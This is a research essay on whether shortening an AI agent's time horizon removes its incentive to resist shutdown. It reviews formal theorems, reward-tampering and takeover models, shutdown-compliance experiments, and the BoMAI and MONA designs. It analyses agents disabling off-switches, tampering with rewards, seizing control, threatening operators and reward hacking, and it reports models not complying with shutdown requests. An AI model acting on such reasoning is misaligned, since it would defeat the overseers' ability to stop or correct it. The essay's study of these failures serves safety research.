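Thornley is also exploring an escape unrelated to time, which is to train agents to violate Completeness. Such an agent can have a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Unlike with indifference, a small improvement to one option need not make the agent prefer it. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad reviews, trained agents in small grid worlds to have preferences only between histories of the same length and to choose at random among the available lengths. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length they got.

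Thorstad objects that this training makes an agent less useful. In one example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by moving onto a button, and it needs the extra time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent extends the game, while an agent with the new training does so only some of the time. Its loss grows without limit as designers add more coins that it can reach in the longer game. Short-sightedness also makes an agent less useful, but an agent with the new training can still plan over the whole game for any given length.

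### The Third Theorem: paying to interfere

In practice, interfering with an off-switch usually takes time away from an agent's task. The coffee robot, for example, makes no coffee while it is working on its off-switch. Thornley's Third Theorem allows for such losses, and it is the one that explicitly includes patience.

The theorem describes each history by how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that the agent achieves 6 units at step 1 and 2 units at step 2, and that the button is pressed at step 3. Pareto Indifference justifies this notation, because it requires the agent to be indifferent between histories with the same units at each step and the same shutdown time. The theorem also assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity.

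Minimal Patience requires that the agent make at least one kind of trade between earlier and later. There must be some history ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ and some numbers e > 0, k and l such that

⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩ ≻ ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩ ≻ ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩

Here ≻ means "is preferred to", and **a**, **b** and **c** are stretches of any length, including zero. The agent gives up e units at an earlier step to gain ke at a later one, and it turns down e extra units now if taking them would mean losing le later.

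For a concrete case, take the history ⟨5, 5⟩, and suppose the agent prefers ⟨4, 7⟩ to it and prefers it to ⟨6, 3⟩. Now compare ⟨5, 5⟩ with ⟨5, shutdown⟩. By Completeness, there are three possibilities:

- The agent prefers ⟨5, 5⟩. By Transitivity, it then also prefers ⟨4, 7⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, so it would give up a unit at step 1 to prevent shutdown at step 2.
- The agent prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩. It then also prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨6, 3⟩, so it would give up a unit at step 1 to cause a shutdown.
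- The agent is indifferent. Both consequences then follow.

The general proof replaces these numbers with variables. It shows what the agent would be willing to give up, but not that anyone will ever offer it the trade. But a useful agent has to make many trades between earlier and later outcomes, and each one creates a case like this.

Thornley's own example again uses the fact-finding agent. Assume that it does not care whether shutdown comes at once or after an empty step. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, which it considers as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. So it would give up all 50 facts at step 1 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering 101 at step 2. An agent that discounts geometrically would do this only if its discount factor were above 50/101, or about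 0.495. A less patient agent would refuse to give up 50 facts but would still give up some smaller number.

Every agent with a discount factor above 0 is minimally patient. With γ = 0.1, for example, it will give up one unit now for anything over ten units at the next step. An agent with a rolling window of two steps or more is also minimally patient, as is an agent with a fixed end date until it reaches its last step. These limits reduce how much the agent would sacrifice to interfere with the button, but not to zero. Thornley stresses that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button.

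Only strict myopia violates Minimal Patience altogether. Thornley expects a strictly myopic agent to be nearly worthless. It would ignore everything beyond the current timestep, which is the interval between one action and the next, so it would seem to people to be "flailing wildly". Thornley does think training agents with time-discounted rewards is promising, provided people can make interference require a greater sacrifice than the agent would ever accept. The value of a moderately short horizon therefore depends on how much the agent must sacrifice to interfere, which the theorem does not include.

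### Nayebi's result for discounting agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presents an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single discounted reward. Proposition 1 covers every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which an agent acts on incomplete information about the state of its environment and receives a reward at each step. Nayebi adds three elements:

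- An action called OFF, which leads to a state with zero reward forever.
- An action called REWIRE, which permanently replaces all subsequent rewards with a constant r̄, more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- A set of states that people regard as catastrophic but that the agent's reward function scores as positive.

According to the proposition, no single reward function makes an agent meet all the requirements for corrigibility in every environment of this kind. The proof has a separate step for each element.

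Choosing OFF yields a total of zero, so an agent that expects a positive total from continuing will not choose it, whatever its discount factor. The model includes no human request to shut down, so this result bears on corrigibility only if choosing OFF represents complying with one.

Strict myopia, which the proposition excludes, would not necessarily help. If the robot earns 1 for working at the present step and 0 for OFF, it prefers to work even if it ignores the future. In Thornley's setting the press takes effect after the present step, but here shutting down means giving up a reward now. A designer could remove this incentive by making the reward for OFF equal to the reward for one step's work. That is much less than a patient agent would need to make up for losing its entire future. A larger reward, however, would make the myopic robot prefer to shut itself down.

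The tampering step is less secure. Nayebi credits REWIRE with the reward r̄ from the moment the agent takes the action, for a total of

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

An honest agent can earn at most M/(1 − γ), where M is the highest ordinary reward. On this count tampering always wins. But the proposition describes REWIRE as replacing *subsequent* rewards. If the new rewards start one step later and tampering itself earns nothing, the total is only γr̄/(1 − γ), and tampering beats an honest M at every step only if

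γr̄ > M

Since r̄ is more than 2M, the inequality always holds when γ is at least 1/2, but it can fail when γ is smaller. For example, with M = 1, r̄ = 2.5 and γ = 0.3, tampering is worth about 1.07, while honest work in the best environment is worth about 1.43.

The proposition still holds despite this problem, because it concerns a class of environments and sets no upper limit on r̄. For any discount factor above 0, some environment in the class has r̄ greater than M/γ, and there the agent tampers. But the proof's stronger claim, that the agent tampers whenever it can, does not hold. Steep discounting prevents tampering for modest gains but not for very large ones, and an agent that controls its own reward signal may be able to set it very high. With the later start, a strictly myopic agent gains nothing from tampering at any value of r̄.

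For the last step, Nayebi connects the catastrophic states to a new state with reward r̄/2, which the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. This reward also lies in the future, so a steeply discounting agent may not go through a catastrophe to get it, but a larger r̄ again restores the incentive. Nayebi extends the proposition to environments in which the whole history matters, and proposes to avoid its result by giving safety rewards priority over a separate task reward.

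### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Thornley and Nayebi start from an agent with given preferences or rewards. Other results concern how many reward functions would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied this for agents that act optimally in fully observable environments with finitely many states. They define "most reward functions" by taking any assignment of rewards to states, rearranging the same rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many arrangements favour each action.

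A small example shows how the discount factor γ affects whether an agent avoids shutdown. The agent can enter an off state, which it can never leave, or room A, where it can stay or move on to room B and remain there. The rewards per step are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, which makes six arrangements. The agent prefers the off state in the two arrangements where the off state has reward 2, and prefers room A in the two where the off state has 0. It also prefers room A if A has 2 and the off state has 1. In the remaining arrangement, the off state has 1, A has 0 and B has 2. The agent then has to take a step with zero reward to reach the best room, and it does so only if γ is above 1/2. A patient agent therefore avoids the off state in four of the six arrangements, and an impatient one in three.

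The threshold depends on the rewards. If the highest is 100 instead of 2, the agent accepts the worthless step whenever γ is above 1/100. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments like this one, at least half of the arrangements favour the action that leaves more options open, at every discount factor. Their proof requires a symmetry: the options after one action must contain an exact copy of the options after the other, including the timing. The example qualifies because the agent can enter room A as quickly as the off state and can stay there. If a corridor led to room A, the symmetry would disappear.

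Their more general result about shutdown doesn't require delays to match in this way, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Temporary losses don't affect that average, so all that matters is where the agent ends up. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, but if it stays on, it can usually reach many other states where it could settle. For most arrangements of rewards, one of those other states is best. By the same reasoning, most reward functions for Pac-Man favour not dying immediately, although most look nothing like the game's score.

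Turner and colleagues prove less for discount factors (γ) slightly below 1. They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and show that an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains power when γ is close enough to 1. They only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to take such actions. An agent with a moderately short horizon therefore falls outside the general theorem, but this is not evidence that it would accept shutdown.

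### Trained agents in new situations

Training shapes what an agent learns to pursue, so agents do not get their rewards by random rearrangement. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. For example, an agent that learned to fetch a coin at the end of each level of a video game may have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, such an agent ran past it to the end of the level.

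Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its training. They place it in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and no reward is negative. Since training doesn't constrain the rewards of unfamiliar states, swapping the rewards of any two gives another goal that fits equally well.

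The proof swaps the shutdown state's reward, which the agent collects once, with the reward of a state to which it can keep returning and collect repeatedly. Suppose the agent's goal gives 5 to shutdown and 1 to a room where it can stay, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Staying in the room is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, the room is worth 10 and shutdown 1, so the agent stays on. If n different states allow this swap, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has at least n counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such rooms, at least three quarters of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, ignoring ties.

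A state is suitable if the agent's expected number of visits to it, discounted by the delay before each visit, is greater than 1. Krakovna and Kramar list a high discount factor γ among their assumptions, but how high it must be depends on how far away the state is. If the agent can enter a state at the next step and stay there, any γ above 0 is sufficient. For a state two steps away, γ must exceed 0.5, for one five steps away about 0.72, and for one ten steps away about 0.82. Shortening the horizon therefore makes distant states unsuitable, but any state the agent can enter at the next step and stay in remains suitable.

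At γ = 0 their formula gives every action the same value, zero. Turner and colleagues instead take the limit as γ shrinks towards 0, where their agent picks the next state with the highest reward. If the agent can choose between being off and three other states, being off has the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements of rewards. As with the robot's delivery, a one-step agent may still avoid shutdown if its one step includes the consequences of being off.

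Thorstad challenges the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one before. Trained models likewise learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. If training included shutdown requests, it should also influence how the agent responds to unfamiliar ones. This undermines the three-quarters figure as a forecast but not the proof, and Krakovna and Kramar themselves describe the assumption as a simplification. The objection applies equally to patient and impatient agents.

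*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that these theorems give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for almost any goal when they rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment. According to the paper, such claims are more informative about agents that may have a chance to gain nearly absolute power.

### Discounting and strict myopia compared

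The table assumes that a strictly myopic agent's present reward does not depend on the next state, and that a discounting agent's γ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

| Result | Premise about time | Does discounting escape it? | Does strict myopia escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley, First Theorem | One step of foresight and a preference between the two futures | No, as long as the futures differ in discounted value | Yes, but all three actions tie |
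| Thornley, Second Theorem | None, but its application assumes that later results matter to the agent | No | The theorem still holds, but gives no reason to interfere |
| Thornley, Third Theorem | Minimal Patience | No, but the agent will pay less to interfere | Yes |
| Nayebi, shutdown step | γ strictly between 0 and 1 | No | Not if continuing pays more than OFF at the present step |
| Nayebi, tampering step | γ strictly between 0 and 1 | Only where γr̄ is no greater than M, if the new rewards start one step later | Yes, if the new rewards start one step later |
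| Turner and colleagues, symmetric environments | None, but the options must match in timing | No, though the majority may shrink to an even split | Yes, all actions tie |
| Turner and colleagues, general shutdown result | γ = 1 | Outside the proof, with a conjecture for γ near 1 | Yes, all actions tie |
| Krakovna and Kramar | γ above a threshold that rises with distance | Only if the agent has no suitable state within reach at that γ | Yes, all actions tie |

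## How a shorter horizon changes the incentive to resist shutdown

The shutdown theorems show that a discounting agent will give something up to interfere with its off-switch, but not how much. A simple model gives the amount. Suppose someone may press an agent's shutdown button at the next step. The agent can give up c units of reward now to lower the probability of the press by q. It earns r at each later step if it stays on, and nothing if it is off. It counts the rewards from H later steps and multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k.

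Interfering raises the agent's expected reward at each of those H steps by q times r, before discounting. The agent therefore gains by interfering when

c < q · r · (γ + γ² + … + γ^H)

H counts the steps after the present one, so strict myopia is H = 0 and a rolling window of five steps is H = 4. The table uses q = 0.5 and r = 1.

| Agent | Most it will pay to interfere |
|---|---|
| H = 0 | 0 |
| H = 3, no discounting | 1.5 |
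| H = 100, no discounting | 50 |
| No cut-off, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No cut-off, γ = 0.99 | 49.5 |

For an agent with no cut-off, the sum in brackets is γ/(1 − γ). A shorter horizon shrinks the incentive to resist shutdown, but only strict myopia removes it. An agent that gives any weight to the next step still gains from interfering if the sacrifice required is small enough.

The model takes the agent's rewards as given, so it avoids an objection that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises against Turner and colleagues. The objection is that knowing what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour tells us little about how that agent will behave. To use the model, though, someone has to estimate c, q and r as the agent itself would.

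### When the threat recurs

Saklakov (2026) works out a related case in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. At every step, people shut the agent down with probability p unless it has already seized control. Seizing control always succeeds and permanently ends the risk of shutdown. A compliant agent is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t, so compliance is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). An agent that seizes control receives no reward on that step and loses a further C, then receives r on every later step, for a total of γr/(1 − γ) − C. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, compliance is worth about 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − C, so the agent takes over if C is below about 48.75.

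With γ = 0.9, compliance is worth about 9.17 and takeover 9 − C, so this agent leaves people in control even if C is zero and takeover loses it only one step of work. In general, if C is zero, takeover is worth more than compliance only when γ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 here. But this threshold falls as p rises. If the owners become worried and p increases to 0.25, the threshold is 0.67, and the agent with γ = 0.9 will give up almost six steps' worth of reward to take over. So an agent that is harmless while its owners are unlikely to shut it down can become dangerous once they are likely to.

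Saklakov considers only agents with no cut-off. If an agent has a cut-off and doesn't discount, a short horizon weakens its incentive to resist a recurring threat of shutdown more than the first inequality suggests. At a risk of 1 percent per step, a compliant agent has a 1 percent chance of being off after one step and a 63 percent chance after a hundred, so ending the risk is worth most at distant steps. With r = 1, an agent that counts 100 later steps will give up as much as about 37 in reward to end the risk, while one that counts 10 will give up at most about 0.53, roughly a seventieth as much.

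In the formula for compliance, the chance of survival multiplies γ, so a risk of shutdown works like extra discounting. Lattimore and Hutter mention the converse, that geometric discounting can represent a constant chance of dying at each step. Frequent shutdowns are a poor way to make an agent short-sighted, though, because the agent can increase its expected score by removing the risk. It can't increase that score by changing its discount factor, at least when the score is calculated with its current factor.

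### The longest safe horizon

Without discounting, the sum in the first inequality is simply H. Interference therefore brings no gain as long as

H ≤ c/(q · r)

With q = 0.5, r = 1 and c = 10, the longest safe horizon is 20 steps. At 20 steps the agent is indifferent between resisting shutdown and allowing it, so a designer would want a shorter horizon. A horizon that was safe when engineers chose it can become unsafe without any change in the agent's objective. If the agent gets better at interfering and c falls to 1, the longest safe horizon falls to 2 steps. If its chance of success q also rises to 1, the limit falls to 1 step. For an agent that discounts future rewards but has no cut-off, the corresponding limit is γ ≤ c/(c + qr). With q = 0.5, this limit falls from about 0.95 to 0.67 as c falls from 10 to 1.

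An agent that is better at its main task does not necessarily have a shorter safe horizon. If interfering with the switch means giving up the reward from n steps of work, then c = nr, and the safe horizon is n/q regardless of r. The safe horizon shrinks when an agent can defeat the switch in fewer steps, so a switch that is slow and difficult to tamper with allows a longer horizon.

### Fixed end dates, rolling windows and growing horizons

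An agent with a fixed end date m has m − k steps left after step k, so the most reward it will give up to interfere is qr(m − k), which falls to zero at the end date. For an agent with a rolling window, the number of steps left stays the same, so its incentive to interfere does too.

A horizon can also grow. If the weight of a reward at step t is 1/(t(t + 1)), Hutter calculates that the agent's effective horizon equals its age. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a theoretical account of an ideal learning agent, notes that with a growing horizon, designers don't have to choose a time scale in advance. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports simulations in which a growing horizon influenced when an agent chose to collect distant rewards. This growth is a disadvantage for shutdown because, at age k, all later steps together weigh k times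 as much as the present one, so the agent will give up as much as qrk in present reward to interfere.

The next table again takes q = 0.5 and r = 1.

| Limit | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date at step 20 | 9.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Rolling window, ten later steps | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Horizon that grows with age | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

If interfering carries a penalty of 3, the agent with the end date gains from interfering up to step 13, the agent with the rolling window gains at every step, and the agent with the growing horizon gains starting at step 7.

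An agent's incentive to resist shutdown fades as its end date approaches, but this is limited reassurance because interference can be permanent. An agent that disconnects its switch at step 1 still has no working switch at step 15, when disconnecting it would no longer be worthwhile. Operators therefore need the strongest protection at the start.

A rolling window is a problem because the agent keeps meeting new opportunities to interfere. With a window of five later steps, the agent could gain at most 2.5 by interfering, so it would leave a switch alone if tampering meant giving up 3. But suppose that one step in a thousand happens to offer a way to tamper that means giving up less than 2.5. The agent has a 63 percent chance of meeting such an opportunity within a thousand steps and a 99 percent chance within five thousand, compared with 2 percent for an agent that runs for only twenty steps.

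The table also covers only rewards that arrive evenly. If the agent instead receives a single reward of 20 for finishing a task at step 20, an undiscounted agent with an end date will give up as much as 10 in reward to interfere at every step before then. If it also discounts with γ = 0.9, that amount rises from about 1.35 at step 1 to 9 at step 19. For an agent with a window of ten later steps, the amount is zero before step 10 and 10 from then on.

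*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on timing. It tested whether seven language models stopped when shutdown requests were inserted at different points in recorded sessions of software work, over 63,000 trials. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the rate of non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent in the earliest part of the sessions to 1.2 percent in the latest, and claims that the task was nearly finished also became more frequent. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the rate peaked at 4.5 percent around the middle and fell to 1.9 percent at the end. In recorded conversations with developers, it stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

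The rise on SWE-bench is what one would expect if finishing the task brings most of the reward, but it is weak evidence about horizons. The reasons models give may not be the real ones, and position in a transcript is only a rough guide to the work remaining. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest early rate on Terminal-Bench, and it often described early requests as suspicious but did so less often later. The trials also measured compliance with a request that had already arrived and did not measure what a model would give up to prevent one.

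### Formal work on time-bounded objectives

Biyani and colleagues list time-bounded objectives among the proposals for countering an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. None of the nine works they cite there has a time limit in its title, and formal treatments of the idea are hard to find. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) contains two relevant designs. Both separate the world the agent acts in from the model it plans with, and designers can deliberately make that model inaccurate.

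The first design is an agent that plans N steps ahead but goes on acting indefinitely, which amounts to a rolling window. The paper claims three advantages for it:

- The agent never starts a project that pays off only after more than N steps, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret.
- Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety.
- In an open conflict, people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness.

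None of these advantages guarantees how the agent will treat the shutdown button. If the agent's model includes the button, the first inequality still applies, with N in place of H.

The second design has a stop button and a timer that halts the agent after a maximum number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer act. The agent plans with a model that leaves out both, so in its plans, pressing the button doesn't change what it can do next. This sets q to zero in the agent's calculations, so it has no direct incentive to prevent a press, whatever its horizon. The timer limits how long the agent runs, but the agent's objective can still extend past that limit.

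Indirect incentives to resist shutdown remain. In the paper's example, an agent that maximises paperclips may plan to threaten people so that they help it. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that threats work better once it has blocked access to the shutdown button. A shorter horizon would make this plan less attractive if the threats took a long time to produce results.

### How long a step lasts

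The same value of H or γ can describe very different agents, because a step may be a token (a short piece of text that a language model produces), a task or a day. In the words of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, "Every damping introduces a time scale". For example, a discount factor of 0.5 per ten-hour working day equals about 0.93 per hour.

Even a strictly myopic robot may resist shutdown if its time steps are long enough. The coffee robot delivers three cups if it leaves its switch alone, and nine if it spends the first hour disconnecting it. If a step is an hour, a strictly myopic robot gains nothing by disconnecting the switch. If a step is a day, the robot is still strictly myopic, because it cares only about today's cups. But the planned shutdown now falls within the present step, so the robot disconnects the switch to get the extra six cups.

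Very short steps make an agent less useful. If a step is one token and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the effective horizon, the distance at which a reward gets half weight, is about 69 tokens, or roughly fifty English words. To give half weight to a reward 10,000 tokens away, an agent needs a γ of about 0.99993.

The agent's speed also matters. If engineers set the horizon at one hour and then make the agent ten times faster, it can fit ten times as many actions into that hour, including attempts to interfere with shutdown. Each attempt may take a tenth as long. A horizon of a fixed number of tokens avoids this problem, but it covers less time in the outside world as the agent speeds up, so slow projects fall outside it.

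### The price in usefulness

With γ = 0.4, Thornley's fact-finding agent fails the test of usefulness because it takes 50 facts now over 101 at the next step, which it values at only 40.4 facts now. But if it were certain to be shut down before the next step and could prevent this with certainty, it would still give up 40 facts now to stay on and discover the 101. At this discount factor, the agent is too impatient to be of much use but still has a strong incentive to prevent shutdown.

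Discounting has this effect because it applies equally to future reward from the task and future reward from staying on. A designer needs a discount factor γ at which useful work is worthwhile and interfering with the switch isn't. Suppose useful work gives up 1 unit of reward now to earn 3 at the next step, which is worthwhile if γ is above 1/3, and interfering gives up 2 units now to raise the next step's expected reward by 2.5, which is worthwhile if γ is above 0.8. Any value between 1/3 and 0.8 then gives an agent that does the work and leaves the switch alone. If interfering gives up only 0.5 units, it is worthwhile whenever γ is above 0.2, so any γ high enough to make the work worthwhile also makes interfering worthwhile.

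A cut-off especially reduces the value of slow projects to the agent. If a project yields no reward until ten steps from now, reducing H from 10 to 9 makes it worthless to the agent. With q = 0.5 and r = 1, the same reduction only lowers the most reward the agent will give up to interfere from 5 to 4.5. The loss on slow projects may be smaller if an overseer supplies the foresight, as in MONA.

Thorstad calls the performance that designers sacrifice for safety a "safety tax", and argues that they should find out how much agents resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept it. With short horizons, the tax depends on how secure the switch is as well as on the agent's goals. When interfering with the switch takes less effort, the horizon has to be shorter, and the agent can do less useful work.

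### A matter of degree

Consensus depends on whether message delays have a bound. Whether messages eventually arrive within a millisecond or an hour affects only how long the computers take to decide.

The incentive to resist shutdown depends on how long an agent's horizon is. A finite horizon alone doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept shutdown, because for any H of 1 or more, the agent will resist if it gives up little enough reward by doing so. Turner and colleagues similarly prove that their measure of power changes continuously with γ. A shorter horizon may also change the kind of power an agent seeks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that optimal agents with γ near 0 may tend to accumulate short-term power, and those with γ near 1 long-term power.

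A guarantee is still possible with a positive horizon if designers also assume that every way of interfering has at least some minimum cost. In the simple model without discounting, an agent then has nothing to gain from interfering if its horizon is no longer than that minimum cost divided by qr. But designers need a numerical lower limit on the cost and numerical upper limits on the horizon, r, and the agent's chance of success, q.

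Finding those figures by trial and error is much riskier here than in consensus. In Dwork and colleagues' protocol, rounds that are too short for the network only delay the decision. If engineers start with a horizon that is too long for their off-switch, the agent may disable the switch, and the engineers may then be unable to stop it and try a shorter horizon.

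## Building short-horizon agents that remain useful

A strictly myopic agent escapes most of the shutdown theorems, but Thornley expects it to be nearly worthless. That is true if the agent has to supply its own foresight. But a consultant paid at the end of each day for that day's advice can still do good long-term work if the client can tell which advice will turn out well. Two designs apply this idea to AI. One places an agent in a sealed room, where it maximises its reward for the current session. The other is MONA, a training method in which an overseer supplies the foresight.

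### The boxed myopic agent

Both designs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it more reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) worry that a very capable agent of this kind would take control of whatever supplies its reward and neutralise anyone able to take it back. They propose Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) as an alternative.

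BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts at most a fixed number of steps. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode begins when an operator starts it and the door locks again. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise its total reward for the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes.

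Suppose BoMAI found a way to gain power in the outside world. It could carry out the plan only through the operator, who would have to leave the room, and by then the episode would be over and its rewards settled. The plan would therefore add nothing to BoMAI's reward. BoMAI gets more reward by printing something the operator judges valuable, such as a promising research proposal, which people can pursue after the episode.

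The argument depends on no information leaving the room while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams and cannot reach the computer. If air leaks into a vacuum, sensors trigger a system that erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford this, and that the operator's job would be less dangerous than coal mining.

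### How the agent learns what its reward depends on

BoMAI has to learn how the room works. It starts with a list of candidate world-models, which are programs that predict the replies and rewards that will follow BoMAI's actions. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it.

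In some episodes, BoMAI lets a human mentor, who is not the operator, choose the actions. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's, to within any chosen margin.

An agent that predicts accurately can still be unsafe. It could model its reward as the number the operator enters, or as the number stored in a particular part of the computer's memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit all the evidence. But an agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that would later alter the stored number.

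BoMAI favours the first kind of model because its prior penalises memory use. A world-model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells of working memory during one, and its prior probability includes the factor β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. A model in which this episode's rewards depend on outside events must track those events during the episode. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens can compute outside events between episodes, and so should need fewer cells. A difference of ten cells reduces the larger model's weight by a factor of about a thousand when β = 0.5, and ten billion when β = 0.1.

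### The limit theorem, and the time before it applies

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to something real that the current episode's actions cannot affect by way of the outside world. An agent planning with a benign model sees no advantage in outside power. Their main safety theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. It has three assumptions:

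- The true environment and the mentor's true way of choosing actions are both among BoMAI's candidates, with prior probabilities above zero.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. The second assumption is the most open to doubt. As preliminary evidence for it, Cohen and colleagues found that, among successful agents on a public leaderboard, tasks with more state variables generally needed wider neural networks, from 20 units for a task with two variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400 units, so the width also depends on how hard the task is. A network can also play a game well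 without containing a model of it.

For any fixed β, the theorem leaves some chance that BoMAI never settles on benign models, and it doesn't limit how many episodes BoMAI may need to do so. Reducing β lowers that chance but may increase the number of episodes needed. The penalty also favours false models that are simpler than the true one. When β = 0.1, a false model that needs ten fewer cells starts with a ten-billion-to-one advantage that only evidence can overcome. The theorem does not apply until BoMAI's models are accurate.

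For that earlier period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. To be harmless, BoMAI needs only to believe that its reward stops when the door opens, and mentors could teach it this early on by opening the door ahead of schedule in some of their episodes. A dangerous plan would require detailed knowledge of an outside world that BoMAI never observes directly, so Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn the protective belief before it could form such a plan. This is plausible, but the information that makes BoMAI useful also teaches it about the outside world, which weakens the argument. In their example, an operator gives BoMAI enough data to propose new cancer treatments.

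BoMAI becomes safe at an unknown episode, much as a partially synchronous network stabilizes at an unknown time. However, Dwork and colleagues' protocol never violates agreement, even before the network stabilizes.

### Ending an episode and ending the agent

The theorem is about ambition in the outside world and does not include a shutdown button, but the design has two decisions that resemble shutdown.

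If the operator opens the door with 15 steps left and an expected reward of 0.8 at each, BoMAI's expected total falls by 12. BoMAI therefore has a reason to print whatever will keep the operator in the room. Any agent with a fixed end date has this incentive, which shrinks as the episode runs out. BoMAI can act on it only by printing text, since it has no control over the door.

The other is the decision whether to start another episode. Once BoMAI plans with a benign model, nothing that happens after the current episode affects its score, so it has no reason to prevent people from switching it off for good. This is the closer of the two to the shutdown problem, and the short horizon has the effect a designer would want, though only in the limit and only for an agent that can act only through text.

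Within an episode, BoMAI can still behave badly. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can learn from a faulty answer and try again, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against a proposal. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. They answer that BoMAI can affect that world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

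### MONA's training rule

Most developers want agents that act directly in the world, which a sealed room prevents. *MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shortens the horizon during training instead. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, such as covering a camera and then breaking a rule the camera was meant to enforce. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails once agents find strategies that people can't recognise as bad, but MONA is meant to work even in that case.

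Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its discounted total reward up to the end of the episode. At step i, MONA trains it to maximise only

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward for that step and Aᵢ, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, engineers cut each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and then train the agent as though every step were a complete episode.

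Suppose the coffee robot can either deliver one cup now or spend the hour repairing its machine, and the overseer expects the repair to lead to five extra cups. The repair scores 0 for immediate reward plus 5 for approval, and the delivery scores 1 plus 0, so even a one-step robot chooses the repair. *MONA* proves the general case. If the approval for each action equals the total reward an optimal agent could go on to collect, the one-step agent performs the whole task optimally. If the approval equals the total reward a particular expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

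The overseer has to base its approval on how good an action looks in advance. It can use the agent's own explanation or, as *MONA* suggests, thousands of hours of human research. It must not use what happened after the action, because then a step that set up a later hack would receive credit for the hack's reward.

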